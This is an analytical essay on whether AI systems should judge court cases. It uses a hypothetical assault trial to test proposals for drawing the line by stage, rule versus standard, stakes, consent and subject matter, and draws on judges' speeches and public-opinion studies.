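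If Cole is entitled only to a judge whose decision can change in response to his arguments, a language model may qualify. Advocates can change its answer, which is why Suttle and Lillis set out to measure how easily they can do it. People who insist on a human listener must therefore want something more. Sourdin and Cornes (2019) warn in *Must a Judge be Human?* that treating a judge as a data processor may deny the humanity of both the judge and the people in court. They assert this more than argue for it, but many people would recognise the feeling. When Cole explains why he was afraid on the steps, he probably wants somebody to understand his fear as well as take it into account correctly.

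A person being judged may also want somebody to answer to him. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have a tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would then sign or revise each draft, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. Suppose a ruling calls a claimant's account of her dismissal inconsistent, and she asks the referee what was inconsistent about it. He can explain why he left that sentence in, but he may never have formed the opinion himself. He would also have had a reason to leave it in, because the agency planned to investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool.

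The agency could answer for a mistake in other ways, by paying compensation and correcting the software, and a claimant who needs rent money may prefer that to a conversation. But if software rejected her account, the agency can't give her a person's reasons for disbelieving her. This complaint is more specific than the general one about humanity, and greater accuracy doesn't remove it. It overlaps with Smith's point that a judge should have a stake in getting the decision right.

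### Does Article 6 require a human tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a criminal charge or a dispute about civil rights to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal". The text does not explicitly require the tribunal to consist of people, and no European court has yet had to decide whether it must. Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (Polish for "the right to be judged by a human") that the requirement is implicit, because the drafters had no reason to spell it out in 1950.

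The drafters certainly assumed that judges would be human, but that alone settles little, because they had no alternative to consider and the European Court of Human Rights interprets the Convention in the light of present conditions. Farooqui also relies on Marcin Górski's argument that a program cannot be independent because the people who design and train it still control it, and on Zou and Lefley's argument that respect for human dignity includes being heard by a human decision-maker.

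Górski identifies a serious danger. A government can't easily make a hundred judges less sympathetic to tenants, but a ministry that ran the courts' software might make it less sympathetic with one update. Human judges also depend on the state, for their appointments and salaries, and legal systems protect them by making them hard to remove. Parliament could protect software too, by giving the courts control of it and publishing every change. Górski's objection is therefore mostly about who controls the machine. Zou and Lefley's argument is about whether the judge is human, but it is only as strong as the moral case for a human listener.

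Farooqui adds that an algorithm can't explain its reasoning in accessible language. Language models can produce such explanations, but these may not describe how the model reached its result. The war crimes experiment suggests that the same is true of human judges' explanations.

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents lawyers, called in 2021 for a right to a human judge at every stage of a case. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence, has told the General Assembly that the right to a tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Neither statement binds a court, though a court looking for signs of consensus would probably cite both.

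Even if this reading prevailed, it might not help Cole much. Farooqui defines the right as one to decisions "made or superintended by human judicial officers", and a judge who approves drafts all day without opening the files could claim to be superintending the decisions.

### Volokh's test and Huq's doubts

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks people should assess judges by their results. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) imagines a program that competes against human judges at writing opinions. If it regularly wins and engineers can protect it adequately against hacking, Volokh would in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment goes into its opinions. He adds that the program only has to be as fair as human judges, not perfectly fair. Lawyers already assess human judges largely by what they write, because nobody can observe a judge's thinking directly.

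The competition would test legal argument better than the weighing of evidence, because readers who had only the opinion could not tell whether it described the neighbour's testimony fairly. Volokh could fix this by giving readers the whole file and a recording of the trial, but the competition would then partly measure whether the opinion agreed with their own interpretation of the neighbour's pause.

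*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome machine judges. It imagines a country founded in 2030 whose "Judge.AI" can also give advisory opinions before people act. A shopkeeper could find out whether a new sign was legal before paying for it. Courts rarely offer such opinions, which would treat people with respect by letting them plan around the law. They would have been less useful to Cole, because no advisory opinion could have told him whether a court would believe the neighbour.

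Aziz Huq, another American law professor, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. His *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) points out that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. He found each possible justification inadequate and would prefer a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion about Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. He considers reasons for the right ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect people's agency in other ways, instead of relying only on a human in the loop.

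Huq seems right to reject a general right to a human decision, which would cover every parking fine and tax refund. But his conclusion leaves room for narrower rights. Someone could reject a right to have a person calculate a tax refund and still think that only people should send Cole to prison.

### People waiting for a judge

The alternative to a machine is often a slow or biased court. Buckland notes that the Crown Court in England and Wales, which tries serious crimes, had more than 60,000 cases outstanding at the end of 2022. He adds that AI judging could help the many people who can't afford lawyers.

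Human judges can also be arbitrary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the New York bail research, the additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest defendants. A low-risk defendant could therefore lose months of freedom because of which judge he got. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. In another comparison, however, a risk tool misclassified more defendants than judges working alone. But researchers can give a program the same case twice and change only the defendant's race. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia observe that nobody can reliably run that test on a human judge.

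Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that even if people judge badly, it doesn't follow that machines should judge, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A minister facing a backlog can also reasonably be told to hire more judges, but that doesn't help a defendant held in a cell whose government has decided not to.

Another question is who would be judged by machines. Levesque (2024) describes "analog privilege", in which well-off people keep human services while everybody else gets automated ones. Courts could easily develop this way, with companies paying for human arbitrators while their customers use the software. If companies kept paying after the machines had matched human accuracy, that would be some evidence that human judges offer something else of value. It might also mean that the companies thought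 a person would be easier to influence.

### The robot court experiments

To find out what the public thinks, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia recruited 1,710 Americans in September 2020 and gave each person one of three stories about a man called John Smith, who loses in all of them. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail on a drugs charge. In the third, he awaits sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he robbed her.

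The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. When the algorithm decided and John had a hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was on a scale from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

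| Average change in the fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Others can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that held a hearing and gave clear reasons about as fair as a human judge who did neither. When both held a hearing, people rated the human judge about 0.65 points higher. Cole would gain nothing from such an algorithm, because his judge already hears him and gives reasons. The first result matters more for people whose cases human courts decide without a hearing.

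The stories described the person and the algorithm as equally capable, but participants did not quite believe it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia estimate that doubts about accuracy explain 29% of the gap and doubts about thoroughness 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explain 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt able to put his case explain only 2%. They suggest the gap could disappear once machines prove more accurate, but by their own estimates about 0.42 of the 0.59-point gap in that analysis would remain if people thought the two equally accurate. All these percentages depend on an assumption that can't be tested with these data, which is roughly that no hidden trait shaped both what participants believed about the judge and how fair they found the procedure.

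These participants had not yet seen ChatGPT, and they were rating somebody else's case. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) studied the arrangement that courts are more likely to adopt, in which a person decides after consulting an algorithm's recommendation. In two experiments, 7,651 people rated decisions made this way, by a person alone or by an algorithm alone. Adding the person closed the gap, even when that person barely scrutinised the recommendation. It closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad algorithm look legitimate.

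People may also mind AI less at earlier stages of the work, such as legal research. In a survey reproduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, participants considered decisions based on an AI tool's legal research as legitimate as those based on a person's, with a small exception in one scenario about a rule against sleeping in a station.

The kind of dispute also seems to matter. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan about 46 legal disputes, then another 596 in a repeat study. Participants strongly preferred human judges for disputes about personal relationships. They were more willing to accept AI in institutional and procedural disputes, though they still preferred a person in most of them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had found no clear difference between the camera, the bail hearing and the manslaughter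 sentence. The two results may be compatible, since three stories cover little of the range of legal disputes and none was about a family or a friendship.

In Schenk (2025), *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, 793 students in Switzerland considered AI as a judge in criminal courts. Both consistency and empathy affected whether they found it permissible, and the lack of empathy mattered more to students who especially value contact with other people. So people may disagree about machine judges partly because they want different things from a court.

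### Feeling heard and being heard

None of these studies can show what a court owes Cole, because people can accept a procedure that wrongs them. The participants who were satisfied with a barely attentive reviewer would presumably be less satisfied if they learned that the same reviewer had approved their own prison sentence in thirty seconds. Public opinion still matters in practice, since people obey the law partly because they think it fair and are less likely to comply with a court they consider unfair.

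A court could invite defendants to speak to a computer and then delete the recording before the program decides. Their fairness ratings might rise as much as after a real hearing, until they learned about the deletion. They would then be rightly furious, because they wanted the court to consider what they had said. They valued feeling heard only because they took it as a sign that the court had done so.

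Shany (2023) helps separate these questions by identifying three elements that advocates have used to justify new human rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. The experiments provide evidence about political support, but little about whether the moral claim is sound. If most people preferred human judges out of habit, that wouldn't make the claim sound.

### A debt claim and a prison sentence

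Suppose a company claims $1,200 on a credit card and the debtor says he has already paid. A bank record can settle this. Nobody is condemning him, and mercy has little place in the decision because the judge shouldn't be generous with the company's money. If an accurate program decides the case quickly and shows which payment it counted, it is hard to see how it wrongs him. He might well get a more careful review than debtors in the Los Angeles court do now.

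Article 6 complicates this, because it covers civil disputes as well as criminal charges. If a "tribunal" must be made up of people, then people must decide even a $1,200 dispute. But in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights allowed officials who were not a tribunal to punish minor offences, provided that the accused could then take the case to a proper court. The same approach could presumably let a program make the first decision in small debt cases.

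If the debtor instead says he signed the agreement because his brother threatened him, the sum is the same, but the case now depends on whether the judge believes a painful story. He has more reason to want a human listener, as the Japanese participants did for disputes about relationships. The amount at stake is therefore not enough to decide which cases need a person.

Punishment is different because a conviction condemns. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that condemnation is part of what distinguishes punishment from a penalty such as a parking ticket. If a program convicts Cole and nobody else considers the case, he goes to prison without anyone having concluded that he deserves it. Legislators have condemned assault in general without considering his case. However accurate the program was, the state would be treating him as a hazard to manage. This seems a better reason to have a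 human judge than role reversal, since it applies even where judge and defendant could never change places. It also explains why Cole would have little to complain about if a machine acquitted him, although Price might.

The argument from condemnation does not apply to bail, because a defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent and the court is mainly predicting what he will do. Accuracy and speed matter more there. A defendant can still reasonably want someone to answer for the decision to jail him, especially because a court can never find out whether someone it jailed would have come back for trial.

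Family cases raise a problem with supposing that a machine judge could be accurate. When separated parents disagree about where their daughter should live, a program can be accurate about school records and travel times, but no fact establishes how much a stable school should count against living near her grandmother. Calling the program "as accurate as a judge" on that question could only mean that it agrees with judges. The parents would have good reason to ask for a person to take responsibility for the choice, because somebody has to make it and the family will live with it for years.

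A defendant who has spent a year in jail awaiting trial may find these objections irrelevant. If a program could try him tomorrow as accurately as a judge could next spring, making him wait also wrongs him, perhaps more seriously than a machine trial would. The right to a human judge exists for his benefit, so it is a poor reason to keep him waiting if he would rather be tried by the program.

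## Where have people proposed to draw the line?

People have proposed drawing the line by consent, by the stage of the work, by whether the law sets a rule or a standard, by how much is at stake, or by the subject of the dispute. A line drawn by consent would let a defendant choose to have a program try him tomorrow rather than wait until spring for a judge. Most of the proposals come from senior judges, who have to advise their colleagues now. Each proposal works for some parts of Cole's case but gives a poor answer, or none, for others.

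### Machines organise, people judge

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI can be invaluable for sorting through vast quantities of material, especially in complex fraud cases, but should never take over the judging (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, June 2026). He considers a judge's impressions and "moral and emotional response" part of the job, and believes AI cannot empathise with people's failings and follies.

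Serving judges have said much the same. Baroness Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee that AI would be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art" (Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions*, 2026). Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued a position statement that autumn. It forbids using AI tools to determine the outcome of a case or to displace a judge's "reasoning, analysis or discretion" (Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). The judiciary is piloting tools for transcription and for summarising documents (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI*, 2026).

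This line is easy to explain and resembles how judges already use clerks. But summarizing evidence already involves interpreting it, as in the summary "Cole threatened Price". Sumption partly anticipates this, because he wants judges to check AI material for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy. That check, however, requires reading the originals, and a judge can't read them all in a fraud case with a million documents, so his safeguard is weakest where he thinks AI is most useful.

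Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the English criminal courts, has suggested that judges rely on AI summaries of witness statements when they make case management decisions, such as how long a trial will need (Storey, *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts*). These decisions look like organising, but a summary used to make them can affect how thoroughly a witness's credibility is tested, before anyone has judged it. Suppose the neighbour's written statement reads, "I think Cole moved first, but it was getting dark," and the summary leaves out her uncertainty and the fading light. The judge might allow half an hour for her evidence instead of half a day, and Cole's lawyer would have less time to ask what she could see.

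People who draw the line by stage also disagree about where some tasks belong. A commercial court in Istanbul used AI to research foreign law and translate foreign texts, but emphasised that weighing the evidence remained the judge's job (Mondaq's *The Judiciary In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, told Storey that "interpretation", apparently between languages, needs a person to catch subtleties and cultural nuances.

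The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary On John Tasioulas* objects more broadly that an algorithm's output raises questions about whether the whole process satisfies the rule of law, even if the output informs only part of it. This objection is fair for a risk score, but if it were applied to every tool, it would also cast doubt on a typed transcript.

### How Sir Geoffrey Vos changed his mind

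Sir Geoffrey Vos, whom Birss is due to succeed as head of civil justice in England and Wales, described a "spectrum" of decisions in November 2024, with pensions, benefits and injury damages at the mechanical end (Bug's *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, in Croatian). He had also said that people would never accept machines making peculiarly human, emotional decisions about their lives. Together these remarks amount to a line by subject matter, with damages on one side and custody of children on the other.

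By May 2025, Vos thought "never" had been too strong. In a speech at Durham University, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), he conceded that some people may prefer a machine "to take the emotion out of" a decision about child custody or the end of a life. He still argued that machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy, and that people value these qualities in a judge.

The concession weakens the case for drawing the line by subject more than Vos acknowledged, since custody was one of its clearest examples. But the person most affected by these two kinds of decision often can't choose who makes them. Parents who agree to let a machine decide are choosing for their daughter, and a family may be choosing for an unconscious patient. Using a machine probably wouldn't remove the influence of emotion either. The models in Liu's experiments often judged victims more favorably,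 so a parent who writes movingly about his suffering might still gain from it. And a daughter's fear of her father is evidence whether a judge or a machine decides the case.

In October 2025 Vos told a legal technology conference that nobody could really explain to him why AI should not assess injury damages. A program would need a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be nearer two years. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, gave three reasons to hesitate all the same:

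- Courts are everyone's last resort, and after an appeal there is usually no way to correct a wrong decision.
- Machines may never fully reproduce human emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight.
- A machine decides from the state of knowledge at one moment, so the law could stop developing, and people could lose the ability to check its answers.

His first reason is a better argument for allowing appeals to a human judge than for having one decide the case at the start, a difficulty he had raised himself in May. The second has little to do with working out damages. The third is the most interesting because it applies even to routine work. Suppose judges gradually award more for facial scars because they come to take the distress more seriously. If a model were trained on the awards of 2025, and later on its own awards, nothing in its training would lead it to do the same. Courts could reduce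 this problem by keeping a sample of each kind of case for human judges. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, similarly warns that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical abilities, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*.

In 2026 Vos based the line less on subject matter and more on consent. At the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, he said that people have a fundamental right to have a human decide final outcomes, unless they have accepted another method in advance (Vos, 2026, *Justice for all, justice for the accused*). In Edinburgh that April he set stricter conditions, saying that citizens should give up a human decision only with "fully informed consent", and only after a careful debate and new legislation (Vos, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*).

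Drawing the line by subject remains popular in practice. According to Bug, a court in Frankfurt tested Frauke, a system that drafts judgments on air passengers' claims. Taiwan tested one that drafts complete judgments in drink-driving and fraud cases, including the facts and the conclusion, for a judge to review. Those drafts address guilt, a question that Vos's original spectrum would presumably have left to people.

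A legal subject also usually raises more than one kind of question. In his Edinburgh lecture, Vos cited the view of a French group, Le Club des Juristes, that assessing injury damages is largely mechanical once a program has the relevant recent awards. That is plausible when both sides agree about the injury. But suppose the claimant says he can't lift anything and the insurer has a video of him carrying one end of a sofa. Somebody has to decide whether he is lying or was having a good day and suffered for it afterwards, and past awards don't help with that.

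### Rules for machines, standards for people

Damages look suitable for a machine because they follow what Vos called "well-established mechanical principles". He contrasted them with decisions such as sentencing, where judges have discretion and there may be no single right answer. Generalising from this contrast would mean letting machines apply rules and leaving standards to people. Posner and Saran's experiments offer some support for that division, since GPT-5 applied the law without error in the Kansas and Nebraska case. Vos adds that machines can produce equally compelling reasons for opposite results, which is a good reason not to rely on them where both results are open.

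But somebody has to decide whether a rule applies. Suppose the neighbour's husband had shouted "Stop it, Cole!" from the window, and the prosecution wanted the court to infer that Cole was attacking Price. The shout is an order and doesn't literally assert anything. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether such implied statements are hearsay. A program could pass doubtful cases to a judge, but it would first have to identify them, and chatbots sometimes mistake a standard for a rule.

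This line is also less useful for evidence than for other parts of the law. A program could apply a deadline for filing a claim, but hardly any rules fix how much a bruise or a hesitation counts. People would therefore still do nearly all the weighing, including many small decisions that a court might reasonably want help with.

### Small claims and reversible mistakes

Vos told an audience at the Old Bailey that most people accept a rougher solution for a dispute about £50 than for one about millions. He likes to cite eBay, which says it resolves 60 million disputes a year. About 90% of them involve no human intervention, according to figures he gave in Sydney (Vos, 2026, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*). Estonia handles money claims of up to €7,000 with a semi-automated system supervised by human officials. Lord Sales might accept automated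 decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially if the parties agree.

But the sum in dispute is a poor measure of what is at stake. €7,000 might be trivial to a bank and all of a family's savings. England has already had a similar argument over mediation. Since May 2024 its courts have automatically referred small claims under £10,000 to mediation, and the Law Society fears a two-tier system in which some people get justice and others get only a "means to end a dispute" (Hobby and Tsagas, *The next phase of civil justice*).

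Supporters can answer that mistakes matter less if a human judge can reverse them. For mistakes about evidence, that would require a fresh hearing before a person, because an ordinary appeal offers little protection. In his Durham speech, Vos himself noted that appeal courts don't allow an appeal merely because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. If a program disbelieved the neighbour, the appeal judges would normally leave that finding alone. Letting losing parties ask for a fresh hearing could still save a lot of time. If 200 of every 1,000 asked, judges would hold 200 hearings instead of 1,000. But the people with the best grounds for a fresh hearing might not ask for one.

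Another version of reversibility is to let machines give non-binding opinions. In slides on possible work for a United Nations working group, Jhangiani (2026) suggests non-binding AI evaluations of international commercial disputes, for use alongside arbitration and mediation. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe include as a core principle that the output of generative AI is never binding and that people always have effective access to a human judge. Two companies that ask for an evaluation want it to influence them, because it may help them settle. A judge is in a different position, and Kentucky's bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even though they weren't binding.

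### Consent and the two-year wait

Vos sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties shouldn't agree to have a machine decide their dispute. Parties who opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator come close to doing this. Consent also matters when an arbitrator relies on a human assistant. ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* describes a South African arbitration from 1999 in which the arbitrator's assistant wrote the first draft of the award. The losing company was furious and called it misconduct, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal found no breach because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work.

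Those were companies with lawyers. Suppose instead that an injured roofer can't work and owes rent. A program offers him £16,000 today, and he expects a judge to award £20,000 in two years. Taking the £16,000 would show that he needs money, not that he trusts the program. The insurer can wait, so it chooses more freely than he does. Two years may be longer than usual, but in England it still takes most of a year to get from a claim to a county court hearing (Prince, *How digital reform could rescue the county courts*). Vos also expects acceptance of machine decisions to "rapidly become automatic". If it does, governments will have less reason to pay for human judges, the wait may grow, and claimants like the roofer will consent even less freely.

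Still, refusing the roofer this option would only leave him waiting. The objection is mostly to the delay, and a court could address it by offering a machine's decision only where a judge is available within, say, three months. The court would also have to tell him how often the program is wrong. In his Sydney lecture, Vos admitted that most countries have neither built the models needed nor tested them for reliability and bias.

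Consent raises more problems in criminal cases. Vos has asked whether an offender should be able to choose a machine to sentence him. Cole might want one if he thought the photographs would anger a judge. But if defence lawyers could run the file through the same program beforehand, offenders would choose the machine only when it was lenient. Sentences would fall for everyone with a competent lawyer, whatever they deserved, and neither Price nor the public would have consented to any of this.

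### A judge with 1,000 recommendations

Most of these proposals assume that a court can tell a machine-assisted decision from a machine-made one. Vos said in Sydney that drawing this line is the problem he finds most difficult. A tool that a judge uses for legal research can also answer the ultimate question in the case, far faster than she can check the answer. If a judge has 1,000 recommendations in front of her, he said, economic and time pressures will "inevitably" lead her to approve them.

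Birss's position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A proper check took 14 minutes in the Los Angeles study, so checking 1,000 recommendations would take about 233 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. A court that bought the program to save time is unlikely to give the judge that long. Vos's "inevitably" may be too strong, since judges often departed from risk scores, but he is right about the direction of the pressure.

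This weakens his demand for consent to machine-made decisions, since courts generally don't ask for consent when a judge only uses a machine for help. A court that couldn't get the parties to agree to a machine's decision could get nearly the same result by giving a busy judge a stack of machine-written drafts.

Two courts tried to identify improper delegation in 2026. In April the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because every legal authority behind its conclusions was nonexistent or irrelevant. The court held that the arbitrator had improperly delegated part of his authority, according to Mondaq's *The Setting Aside Of An Arbitral Award Caused By AI "Hallucinations"*. In July Justice Ingrid Opperman of South Africa considered a judgment about whether two children should move to a cheaper school. The judgment contained 11 errors, including a case that did not exist.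 She did not find that anyone had used AI, but wrote that if "the true decision-maker was a machine", this would have violated the constitutional right to a fair hearing, as ITWeb reports.

Opperman's principle is sound, but invented cases in a ruling are poor evidence of whether the judge or the AI decided. A judge can reach her own decision and then foolishly ask a chatbot for citations to support it. If a judge lets a better program decide everything and cites only real cases, no appeal court will notice.

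Birss's own habits suggest a more useful test, which is whether the judge already knows enough to recognise an acceptable answer. He finishes writing a judgment before he uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies and unclear passages (Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, 2026). In 2023 he let ChatGPT write part of a judgment, but on a question where he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. When a tool describes the neighbour's evidence, a judge can meet this test only after reading her transcript. A judge who hasn't read it also can't meet the control conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed.

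Vos hopes for international agreement. The Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts, which had members from 67 jurisdictions by 2025, is trying to draw up principles on machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. It discussed AI at its meetings in Doha in 2024 and New Delhi in 2025. In New Delhi, Justice Surya Kant, who was about to become Chief Justice of India, said that technology must "augment not replace" human discernment (Bar and Bench's *AI is the most transformative force of our generation*). None of the publications listed on the forum's website covers AI, and in August 2026 Vos still described the principles as work in progress. The principles would concern commercial disputes and arbitration, so they would not help Cole.

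### Cole's case under each line

The table shows how a simple version of each line applies to the eight steps of Cole's trial. The consent line, following Vos, requires agreement when a machine makes a decision but not when it assists.

| Step | Stage | Rule or standard | Stakes | Consent | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and sort the file | Machine | Machine | Machine, if the court keeps a recording | Machine | No answer |
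| Summarise the neighbour's evidence | Machine | Person | Person | Machine | No answer |
| Decide what "you'll be sorry" meant | Person | Person | Person | Machine if both sides agree | Person |
| Infer from it who started the fight | Person | Person | Person | Machine if both sides agree | Person |
| Judge the neighbour's credibility | Person | Person | Person | Machine if both sides agree | Person |
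| Decide how far emotional force counts | Person | Machine for the sister's statement, person for the photographs | Person | Machine if both sides agree | Person |
| Apply the law | Person | Machine for fixed requirements, person for "reasonable" | Person | Machine if both sides agree | Person |
| Give reasons | Person, with AI checking the finished text | Person | Person | Machine if both sides agree | Person |

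Without consent, all the proposed lines leave it to a person to interpret the message, draw the inference and judge the neighbour's credibility. They differ on whether AI may summarise the evidence, a task for which courts are already trying out AI tools. This matters because all three decisions can depend on what the summary left out. The line based on subject matter doesn't settle who should do the first two steps, because it classifies whole decisions rather than the steps within them, and a criminal trial and a parking dispute both need transcripts.

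The entry for the sister's statement supports dividing the work by rules and standards. The statement should play no part in the verdict, so a program could hold it back until the judge has decided whether Cole is guilty, and she wouldn't have to try to disregard it.

Suppose that Price also sues Cole for £900 of dental work, and the neighbour gives the same evidence with the same pause. If the line is drawn by stage, a person still has to decide whether to believe her, but if it is drawn by stakes, a machine may decide. Drawing it by subject is no clearer, because working out the dental bill is a calculation and deciding who hit whom is not. Price might also agree to let a machine decide while Cole refuses.

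A supporter of drawing the line by stakes could say this is right, since losing £900 by mistake is much less serious than going to prison by mistake, and civil courts already accept weaker proof than criminal ones. That is reasonable, but the program is no better at interpreting a pause when the claim is small. A coin toss would also be quick and cheap, but low stakes don't make it an acceptable way to decide whether the neighbour is telling the truth.
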